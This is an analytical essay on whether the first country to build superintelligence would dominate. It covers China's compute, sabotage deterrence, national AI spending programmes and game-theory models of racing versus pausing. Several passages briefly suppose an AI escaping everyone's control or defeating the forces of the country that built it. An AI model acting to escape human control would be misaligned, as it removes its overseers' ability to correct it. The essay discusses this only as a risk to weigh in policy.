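The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest site stood at about 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and has doubled every seven months since. Horinger is therefore a little over two years behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100s in early 2028. If the record kept doubling at the same rate, the largest site would by then have about 35 times as much computing power as Horinger.

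But at least two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and companies can spread their work over several sites. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that they also rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud companies. Converting every chip into H100 equivalents is also crude because it counts only peak speed, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions against relying on that alone. A chip with too little memory spends much of its time waiting for data.

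The gap looks far smaller when measured by electricity. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that China's data centres have over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 in the United States. But that total includes buildings that host online shops and e-mail, and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Yew and Wen (2026) suggest in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's ability to build power stations quickly could help it narrow the gap. Cheap electricity makes it easier to tolerate inefficient chips, but it does not remove the need to manufacture them.

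The tightest limit on China's AI compute is Huawei's chip output. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Export controls keep the best manufacturing equipment and memory out of China, but the US government could undo much of their effect by allowing chip sales. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

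China is two years behind in its largest data centre but only five to eight months behind in its models. Efficient methods and copying have made up for most of its shortage of chips. This may not continue if AI takes over AI research, because the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on its chips. A Chinese company that reached the starting point four months late with a fraction of the compute would be in the same position as the company in the table that fell from 40 months behind to 70.

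### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies most benefit the country that spreads them through the most industries. This takes decades, and it depends less on brilliant inventors than on large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs. He rejects the usual account, in which a country becomes the leading power by inventing the most exciting new industry and collecting the profits.

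Ding compares three industrial revolutions:

- **Britain, from about 1780 to 1840.** France had scientists at least as good, and trained its best engineers at elite state schools. Britain had far more mechanics who could build and repair iron machinery, and put it to use in one trade after another.
- **The United States, from about 1870 to 1914.** Germany led in chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry of the time. But it was the United States that overtook Britain, and Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gun factories to makers of sewing machines and bicycles. American colleges trained mechanical engineers in large numbers.
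- **The United States and Japan, from about 1960 to 2000.** Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the world's leading economy. It never did. American firms of every kind adopted computers more widely, helped by a larger supply of software engineers.

Three cases are a small sample, and it is easier to say which technology was general-purpose in hindsight. Britain also invented much of the machinery that it spread so well. Still, the German and Japanese cases count against the view that leading the most advanced industry is enough.

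A believer in the dominance claim can reply that a superintelligence would manage its own adoption. A dairy that wanted to automate in 1995 had to find an engineer who understood both software and milk processing. A superintelligence could study the dairy's pipes, write the control program, order the valves and teach the staff to use them. If Ding is right that countries run short of ordinary engineers, AI would fill that shortage.

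This is the best answer to Ding, even if approving the plan and fitting the valves would still take time. The bigger problem is that an AI that handles its own adoption would do so for anyone who had it. If a rival could download a similar model four months later, that model would automate the rival's dairies too. The inventor would therefore gain an advantage over rivals only if it kept the AI to itself or had many more chips to run it on.

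### Is China racing for AGI?

Most observers of Chinese policy describe a country with different aims from those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although American politicians often talk as though China were running the same race. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, writes that the United States makes moonshot attempts at AGI, while China cares more about practical uses and getting the technology into its economy. Wu (2026), in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?*, similarly argues that China is betting on models that are cheap and good enough for mass use, which also reduces what American companies can charge. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this reading, since it aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 90 per cent penetration by 2030 and sets no date for AGI.

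There is also evidence that China is racing for AGI. DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive talked about going beyond it to superintelligence. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, although data centres are useful whether or not the goal is AGI. In a report for CNAS, Stokes considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a "messy and still-developing mix" of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't, and may never become, the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

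The chip shortage makes it harder to tell which reading is right. A country that couldn't get enough chips to race for superintelligence would sensibly concentrate on cheap, useful models even if it would rather race. What it did after buying a large number of foreign chips would be better evidence of its preference than its plans are. Ding has argued that China is worse than the United States at spreading new technologies, so it might do badly even in the race it seems to have chosen.

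If China is mainly pursuing adoption, fear of a Chinese superintelligence gives the United States less reason to rush to build its own, but China could change course. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, calls China an aggressive fast follower and thinks neither country is likely to gain a lead large enough for dominance. Part of Drexel's case, made in June, was that even optimistic researchers were becoming sceptical of a sudden take-off. Five months later, METR's report on Anthropic led many of them to think one more likely.

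### Sabotage as deterrence

A country that is falling behind could try to stop the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base the deterrence half of *Superintelligence Strategy* on this possibility. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one country seems about to gain control of a superintelligence, its rivals have strong reason to disable the project first. The rivals could start with spying, then use hacking to corrupt a training run or damage the power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Because every government knows this, none would dare to bid openly for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already roughly describes the situation. They want governments to make it more stable by spelling out how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

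Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND replied in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds and that sabotage would be practical. Under mutual assured destruction, a government that wants to avoid disaster only has to refrain from attacking, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first. It also has to guess what its rival's computers are doing, because a training run for a dangerous AI can look much like one for a better chatbot.

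In the example of the two companies, China would also have only from January to May to discover the American breakthrough, decide that it was decisive and carry out the sabotage. The damage would also have to last. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. An AI company could restore its model from a backup, and its staff would still know everything they had learned. American saboteurs would also face dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, which Gul counts as a strength because there is "no single point of failure".

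The American government might not believe a rival's threat to bomb Tennessee, because doing so would mean war with a nuclear power. A threat of quiet hacking is more believable, and the hacking could delay the leader by some weeks. That might be enough to protect a rival that was four months behind and catching up, but not one that was falling further behind every week.

Other RAND researchers have examined alternatives to racing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make itself resilient enough to avoid disaster however the race goes, rather than try to win it or slow it down. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games. When the models include dangers shared by both sides, such as losing control of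 the AI or terrorists obtaining it, cooperating to stop it from spreading can become worthwhile for both.

### If no country wins

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, covers outcomes other than one country holding the lead. Its eight scenarios include American dominance ("The New '90s") and Chinese gains ("Cold War 2"), but also a coalition of democracies that shares the benefits, companies and other groups that gain power at the expense of governments, and an AI that escapes everyone's control.

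Companies already hold the models, the chips and most of the people who understand them. Segal warns that companies could cut a weak state off from AI in a tax dispute, and that with superintelligence they could launch cyberattacks or build new weapons of their own. If an American company built superintelligence first, the lead might therefore belong to the company rather than to the United States. The government could try to seize the company, but the company would have better advice than the government.

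A coalition is plausible because no country can make the best chips alone. Nvidia designs them in California, but a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, using Dutch machines and largely Korean memory. Any of these governments could demand a share of the benefits in return for supplies, but it would have to do so before the leader had enough chips to manage without further supplies.

If a malfunction led every country to halt development, as in the scenario called "The Corked Bottle", the leader might keep its existing models and data centres, but it would stop advancing. It would be only four months of ordinary progress ahead of its rivals, unless it had already begun to speed up.

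## How are the forecasts used to argue for rapid national investment?

Few governments justify their AI budgets by predicting superintelligence. The prediction appears mostly in documents by advisers who want crash programmes. Governments have usually justified the programmes they adopted by promising growth, better science or independence from foreign suppliers. This distinction became less clear in September 2026, when President Trump ordered US federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

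### The call for a Manhattan Project

The best-known call for rapid investment came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half of this definition describes AGI and the second half comes close to describing superintelligence, so Congress could not have used it to decide when the programme had succeeded.

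The commissioners wanted Congress to authorise and fund multi-year government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted AI equipment to receive a DX rating, the highest priority in a system that requires manufacturers to fill government orders before others. A factory with orders for transformers from a hospital and an AGI data centre would have to supply the data centre first.

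The recommendation gives no date for AGI and cites no forecast. Elsewhere, the commissioners argue that the country that leads in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power and profit far into the century. They also found that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total compute and AI models. That lead makes a wartime effort seem less urgent.

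Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission had offered no specific investment strategy. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told them that "China is racing towards AGI". His one concrete suggestion, in the fuller version of the story published by ThePrint, was to speed up data centre permits, because an energy shortage was holding back the training of large models. Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the United States had to be the first mover, but left the details of the programme to the executive branch.

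The commission has since made the same argument for quantum technology. Its next annual report said that "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" would control the digital economy's encryption, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). This argument could be made for any promising technology, so it can't be used to decide which one deserves a crash programme.

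By 2026 the commission was paying more attention to the use of AI. USCC's working paper *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's factories produce data as they adopt AI, which can then improve the AI. China could gain an advantage this way even if American export controls kept the best training chips out of the country. Chapter 8 of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers China's bid to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. The main AI proposals in Radio Free Asia's summary of that report, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), do not depend on superintelligence. One is for independent security checks on Chinese models in sensitive uses. The other would require companies that export advanced chips to China to show that the sales did not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers.

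### How a forecast became a deadline

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, wrote in an early 2025 memo to the president that "the next level of AGI" was expected that year. It cited two sources for this, an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and an article by the think tank's own president, Ylli Bajraktari.

Altman's essay was more cautious. He wrote that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and noticeably change what companies produce. The memo also uses a Google DeepMind scale that counts the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging" AGI. An AI reaches the next level by matching a typical skilled adult at a wide range of tasks. A president who didn't know the scale could easily have read a prediction about useful office assistants as a deadline for something like superintelligence.

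The memo recommends several "moonshot" programmes at once, so that the effort could continue if one failed. A general would run a large AI cluster on a military base near Washington, and a national infrastructure bank would offer cheap loans and buy stakes in big projects. The National Security Council would prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries used against the United States. The memo calls these plans affordable but gives no cost estimate.

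Unlike the commission, the think tank offered evidence that China wanted AGI, naming two Beijing research institutes that openly stated that goal. It also compared electricity generation in 2022, when China produced about 8,950 terawatt-hours and the United States about 4,439. But by its figures, private AI investment in 2023 was almost nine times as large in the United States as in China.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) rely more heavily on forecasts. They run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the American government on AI security, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. They cite Aschenbrenner's argument that superintelligence may well arrive before 2030. They also report that many people in Silicon Valley thought AI was less than a year from automating most software engineering, and that current and former employees of AI companies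 sincerely believed this.

Those employees were partly right. AI was soon writing most of Anthropic's code, but in August 2026 even Kokotajlo thought it was probably more than a year away from replacing a leading company's programmers.

Harris and Harris acknowledge that superintelligence may not come soon. They want the United States to prepare anyway, because a secure data centre takes years to build and security can't be added quickly to a finished one. If the insiders are right, they write, the country might have to start building a secure gigawatt-scale site within months. They also argue that it should disrupt rival projects and set up a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person could control the AI.

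They disagree with the commission about what would lose the race. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, and conclude that "there is no lead for us to lose" until the companies are secure. If so, using the commission's contracts and priority orders to speed up those companies would mostly give China better models to steal, unless strict security came first.

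### What American governments have adopted

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) presents AI as a race that the United States must win. It predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, but gives no date for superintelligence. Most of its measures, such as faster permits, a stronger electricity grid, training for electricians and exports to allies, would help any kind of AI industry. It also recommends tighter controls on the chips and chip-making equipment that reach China.

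The Genesis Mission followed in November 2025. The order that created it compares its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission's purpose is to speed up science. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as a partnership of 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the national laboratories. The Department of Energy wants it to double the productivity of American research within a decade. A programme like that could succeed without superintelligence, using AI that only helped chemists choose experiments.

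On 29 September, the White House announced that the term "Super Intelligence" would replace "Artificial Intelligence" (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, so agencies had to use the term before its meaning was settled. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that, days later, the president put the director of national intelligence in charge of a group that also included the vice-president and the treasury secretary.

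The new name, "super intelligence", can make an ordinary claim about industry sound like a forecast. The Action Plan of 2025 argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. That claim was about who sells chips, software and cloud services. The White House now makes almost the same claim on its website about the country with the largest "SI ecosystem". The website uses the term broadly, including for a competition for schoolchildren, but someone who takes it in its usual sense will read the new version as a claim that superintelligence will bring dominance. The government has added no evidence for that claim.

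Congress has a different reason to spend. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. The committee chairmen compare this to Huawei's telephone equipment. A congressional committee called the equipment a threat in 2012, but carriers, mostly small rural ones, kept buying it, and taxpayers later paid billions of dollars to remove it. The report's first set of recommendations is to "Build the American Alternative". That would make sense even if models never got much better, because a water company, for example, can depend too heavily on ordinary software.

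### Britain, the European Union and South Korea

Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025), which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, contains 50 recommendations. They include a twentyfold increase in public research compute by 2030 and zones where data centres can get power and planning permission faster. The government based its case on growth, citing an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year. The plan also proposed a unit to support British companies at the frontier, on the grounds that Britain should make AI as well as buy it. This concern about influence is closer to the American arguments, but the plan does not claim that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate.

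The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The announcement focused mainly on European industry and independence from American and Chinese suppliers. Three months later, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen used a forecast to argue for a more flexible EU budget. She said that when governments negotiated the existing seven-year budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, but that the Commission now expected this "already next year".

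Dozens of scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. When asked for its sources, the commission had cited remarks by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. The scientists objected that these people had products to sell. Her conclusion is easier to defend than the date she gave, because a budget fixed for seven years will probably be a poor fit for fast-changing technology whether AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 or 2036.

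South Korea wants to become one of the world's three leading AI powers. In November 2025 President Lee Jae-myung asked parliament for 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in 2026, three times as much as the year before. He told parliament that a day's delay put a country a month behind in the industrial age and a year behind in the information age, but would put it a generation behind in the age of AI. But the programme is based on the assumption that countries can catch up. It pays Korean companies to build models that reach 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best, and subsidises the use of AI in factories.

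| Document or programme | Forecast of AGI or superintelligence | Main reason given for spending |
|---|---|---|
| USCC, 2024 | None with a date | Reaching AGI before China |
| Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025 | "Next level of AGI" in 2025 | Dominance in AGI |
| Harris and Harris, 2025 | Possibly before 2030 | Protecting a decisive technology from theft |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | None with a date | Industrial leadership and security |
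| Genesis Mission, 2025 | None needed | Faster science |
| House report, 2026 | None needed | Independence from Chinese models |
| Britain, 2025 | None with a date | Productivity and British companies |
| European Union, 2025 | Near-human reasoning in 2026, in one speech | Industry and independence |
| South Korea, 2025 | None with a date | Industry and catching up |

### The arguments for hurrying

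The most common argument is that a rival will build superintelligence first. It assumes that a lead lasts, since coming second by four months would otherwise do little harm. It also assumes that the rival is trying to build superintelligence. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful tool for other ends, rather than AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to limits on the industry as well as to government policy. Even if a rival is racing for AGI, the argument supports American spending only if the money changes who leads.

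Lee's warning about lost generations is an extreme form of the argument that delay can't be made up, which depends on AI speeding up its own development. Lee was speaking figuratively, as losing 25 years in a day would require the leaders to advance about 9,000 times as fast as the laggards. But officials need a realistic estimate of the speedup to decide how much to spend on moving faster. At METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic, a one-year delay would mean losing less than two years of ordinary progress. That would hurt a company that sells frontier models much more than a country that buys them.

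The argument from construction times is stronger, because a government can't buy a finished power station in an emergency. Suppose a power station and its data centre take five years to build and work begins in 2027. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, they will be finished four years too late to affect who builds it first, though they may help to run it afterwards. If it arrives in 2050, the government could have waited until the 2040s to start building. So construction times justify starting now only if superintelligence is likely to arrive some years, but not decades, after 2032, or if the country will need the electricity anyway. People often combine this argument with very early forecasts, which weaken it.

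The remaining argument is that public money must fill gaps that companies leave. It assumes that national spending changes which country leads, and it is stronger for some gaps than for others. Harris and Harris make a good case for public spending on security. An AI company bears the full cost of hiring guards, vetting staff and replacing suspect components, but if spies steal its model, much of the harm falls on the rest of the country, so the company has reason to spend too little on security. Supporters of a government-backed bank that lent to ordinary commercial data centres would have to show that private lenders had turned down projects worth building.

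### How much money is involved?

Public research budgets are far smaller than company spending. American federal agencies requested $3.1 billion for AI research in the 2024 fiscal year, according to *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities in Artificial Intelligence* (Petersen, 2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) lists 2026 spending plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. If the four companies carry out these plans in full, they will spend the agencies' whole annual request in less than two days.

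The comparison is not exact. Most of the companies' money pays for data centres, some of which are not used for AI, while the federal figure covers research. The government also spends money on AI outside research, such as on software for the armed forces.

Announcements often combine money that has been spent with money that may never appear:

| Amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion | US federal AI research, fiscal 2024 | Requested |
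| About $410 billion | Capital spending by four American companies, 2025 | Spent |
| Up to $740 billion | Capital spending by the same four, 2026 | Planned |
| More than $3 trillion | Future spending by the four and Oracle, as of October 2026 | Committed, partly in leases of up to 30 years |
| $500 billion | Stargate data centres in the US, over four years from January 2025 | Announced by OpenAI and partners |
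| €200 billion | EU AI investment, from February 2025 | Announced, about three-quarters of it private |
| 10.1 trillion won | South Korea's AI budget, 2026 | Proposed in November 2025 |

The $3 trillion figure is Bloomberg's count, which The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The count includes energy contracts and some items unrelated to AI. Adding it to the $740 billion would count some spending twice, because a company may have promised this year's chip purchases in last year's contract.

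These sums make the Manhattan Project a poor model for public funding. In 1942 no company was going to build an atomic bomb by itself, so the government had to pay for nearly everything. Today companies are spending many times what the commission's programme could plausibly have added.

### Critics and supporters

*China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, which the journalist Garrison Lovely published in Obsolete the day the commission released its 2024 report, criticizes the evidence behind the report. The 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending the race. Lovely found nothing in it to support Helberg's claim about China. The report also refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes OpenAI as a model.

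Lovely compares the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States, and the United States built many more of its own. Later intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four when the United States had dozens. Lovely warns that an American crash programme meant to win a race with China could persuade China to start racing.

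A mistake about a product's name doesn't show that AGI is unimportant, and official Chinese plans may not reveal what leaders privately want. But the commission was asking for a wartime effort, and after the Fifth Generation episode it should have shown that China was making one.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, warns more broadly against basing national strategy on technology leaders' manifestos about the "godlike capabilities" they are creating. The firm thinks such claims encourage officials to focus on current American strengths and overlook how China might use different strengths as AI changes. It also thinks they make officials too ready to assume that other governments will give up some sovereignty for American technology.

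Several people and companies that promoted the race stood to gain from it. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. OpenAI asked for more government funding for AI a week before the commission's report, which recommended contracts for companies like it. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the president signed the renaming order in September 2026 after a White House summit with technology executives, who signed their own accord. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

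Urgency also weakens ordinary checks. Congress usually decides each year whether a programme deserves more money, but multi-year contracts make it harder to stop one that is failing. A DX rating puts a programme's orders ahead of other customers' without anyone having to compare their needs. If officials believe a month's delay could ruin the country's future, they may treat an auditor's questions as a danger.

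Supporters can answer that the people who know most about frontier AI nearly all work for companies that sell it, so a government that ignored them would learn about progress late. Some advocates also take positions that are hard to explain by self-interest. Harris and Harris accuse AI companies of silencing employees who warned about security, and call for expensive restrictions on how the companies work. Their own firm could still gain from more spending on AI security. Many of their recommendations would be useful even without a national project. For example, an AI company that stores medical records should keep out foreign spies whether or not it builds a superintelligence.

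### The same forecasts as a case for restraint

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. The statement starts from AI companies' goal of building superintelligence within the coming decade. Aschenbrenner started from a similar forecast but concluded that the United States should build it first. The main difference is that Aschenbrenner worries more about China building it first, while the signatories worry more about anyone building it before knowing how to control it.

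On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. Advocates of a crash programme use the same warning to argue for moving faster. Burnham instead proposed a "Manchester Compact", an agreement that people must always keep control of AI, that risks and incidents must be disclosed, and that there must be independent checks. Britain will seek support for it while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would not require Britain to abandon its data centres or research compute.

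An agreement of this kind also makes a demanding assumption, that countries will keep their promises or that others can catch them if they don't. A government can photograph a rival's data centre from space, as Epoch AI did with Huawei's, but the photograph won't show whether the chips are serving customers or training the next model. Advocates of racing often assume that such checks will fail. Very short timelines are also a problem for advocates of restraint, who have to show that checks could work before superintelligence arrives.

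A government could also try to slow its rival without speeding up its own AI development. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, places self-improving AI at the centre of the American debate about technology controls. It examines the choice between trading chips for concessions from China and strictly enforcing limits on what China can buy. If AI will soon do AI research, China could use the chips it buys to automate that research, so the forecast makes strict controls more attractive even to someone who opposes a national AGI project.

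In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Meanwhile, the White House states on its website that America is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but both continued building missiles.

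## Does the evidence justify spending fast?

A crash programme could be worth funding even if the dominance claim is probably false, just as a health ministry can be right to stockpile vaccine for an epidemic that has a one-in-thirty chance of coming. That depends on how much the programme raises the chance of winning, what a win would be worth and what harm the hurry might do.

### A small chance of a very large gain

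Suppose a government is considering a $100 billion programme to reach superintelligence before anyone else. All the numbers in this example are invented. The government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives within its planning period, a 50 per cent chance that it converts into national power, a 30 per cent chance that a lead lasts and a 30 per cent chance that the programme changes which country leads. Multiplying these gives

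0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or a 2.7 per cent chance that the money makes the country dominant.

This treats the links as unrelated but, like the six premises, several of them depend on how much AI speeds up its own development. The table splits the future into a fast world and a slow world, equally likely, and keeps the same averages:

| | Fast world | Slow world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
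| Superintelligence arrives in time | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| It converts into power | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| The lead lasts | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| The programme changes who leads | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| All four | 10.8% | 0.2% | 5.5% |

The chance of success doubles, although none of the four averages has changed. But correlation can also lower the chance of success, because anything that takes years to build may be finished too late in the fast world. If the programme therefore has a 10 per cent chance of changing the leader in the fast world and a 50 per cent chance in the slow one, the average is still 30 per cent, but the chance of success falls to about 2 per cent.

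Any of these chances could justify the programme. If dominance were worth $10 trillion to the country, a 2.7 per cent chance of it would be worth $270 billion, well above the cost. A 97 per cent chance of failure would therefore not be enough reason to reject the plan.

The same arithmetic can give a negative result if hurrying makes a disaster more likely. Suppose that losing control of the AI, or fighting a war over it, would also cost the country $10 trillion, and that the programme raises the chance of this by two percentage points. That adds an expected loss of $200 billion, so the programme's expected net benefit is 270 − 200 − 100, or minus $30 billion. The programme is not worthwhile if it adds more than 1.7 points of risk, and nobody can estimate the danger of a superintelligence that precisely. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the limit would be 0.17 points.

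A programme might instead reduce the danger by putting a careful country ahead of a reckless one. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that only "a healthy lead" would give democracies a margin of error. But a six-month lead helps only if the country is willing to use that time for safety tests rather than to stay in front.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* applies the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that everyone shares and reasons that come from a particular role. An American president has special duties to Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of humanity. If an AI escaped control and killed people everywhere, counting only American losses would leave out most of the dead.

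### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence should be afraid to race. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival.

On those assumptions, a race could easily start a war. If an American project were about to cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, China would have strong reason to attack the project before it finished, perhaps with hacking or conventional missiles to try to keep the war small. The United States would be safe from such an attack only if China didn't understand what superintelligence meant, didn't know about the project or expected to win the race. But the case for racing assumes that China does understand. A project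 that needs gigawatts of electricity is very hard to hide. And if China has good reason to expect to win, the United States can't count on winning.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence, but they point out that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. They also think such an AI would be decisive only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to respond, which would leave its own engineers little time to find faults. Even an obedient superintelligence could end democracy in the country that owned it, because whoever gave it orders could use it against courts and voters. Racing to build one adds to this danger by making secrecy seem necessary.

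This argument answers the strongest form of the dominance claim well. It is weaker against someone who wants AI for economic growth or ordinary military strength, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Its weakest part is the claim about war, because sabotage might do little lasting damage, and a government that cared most about survival might not dare to bomb a nuclear power.

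*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns of a risk of war that doesn't depend on superintelligence being decisive. Neither side can measure how good the other's AI is the way it can count aircraft and missiles, so two governments could both expect to win a war. One of them might not know that hackers had already broken into its command system. A government that feared it was falling behind might also let a machine decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. The paper also says that AI could help keep the peace, for example by monitoring arms agreements.

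They also warn of a simpler danger, which is that the country that starts the race could lose it. They think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into a race.

Even winning the race might not give a country a lasting advantage. A passage in *Winning Arms Races*, on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, challenges supporters of a race to explain what the winner would do next. A winner that lets other countries catch up has gained a year or two. To stop them, it would have to be ready to coerce nuclear powers, and people who ask for money to fund the race should say so.

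### When would a halt be in a country's own interest?

Critics of a halt usually say that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when this is true. In its model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing to make their AI as safe as possible, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. Both states risk disaster only if the one that builds it had raced. The paper sets that risk at 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers.

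A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster costs C. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W measures how much first place matters. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C]

where s is the chance that its own AI would be safe and t is the chance that its rival's would be. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 82 per cent of the time. The formulas then give a state these payoffs:

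| Cost of disaster (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, racing pays better whatever the rival does. Both states therefore race and get 0.28, though each would get 0.50 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a halt have in mind. When C is 5, each state does best by copying the other, so both would pause if they trusted each other to do so. When C is 10, pausing is better even against a rival that races. The first change happens when C is about 1.6, and the second when it is about 8.9.

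An uneven race is harder to stop. Suppose one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. It does best to pause whenever C is above about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. But the weaker state does best to keep racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6, because hurrying is its best chance of overtaking. So when C is between those values, only the stronger state has reason to pause.

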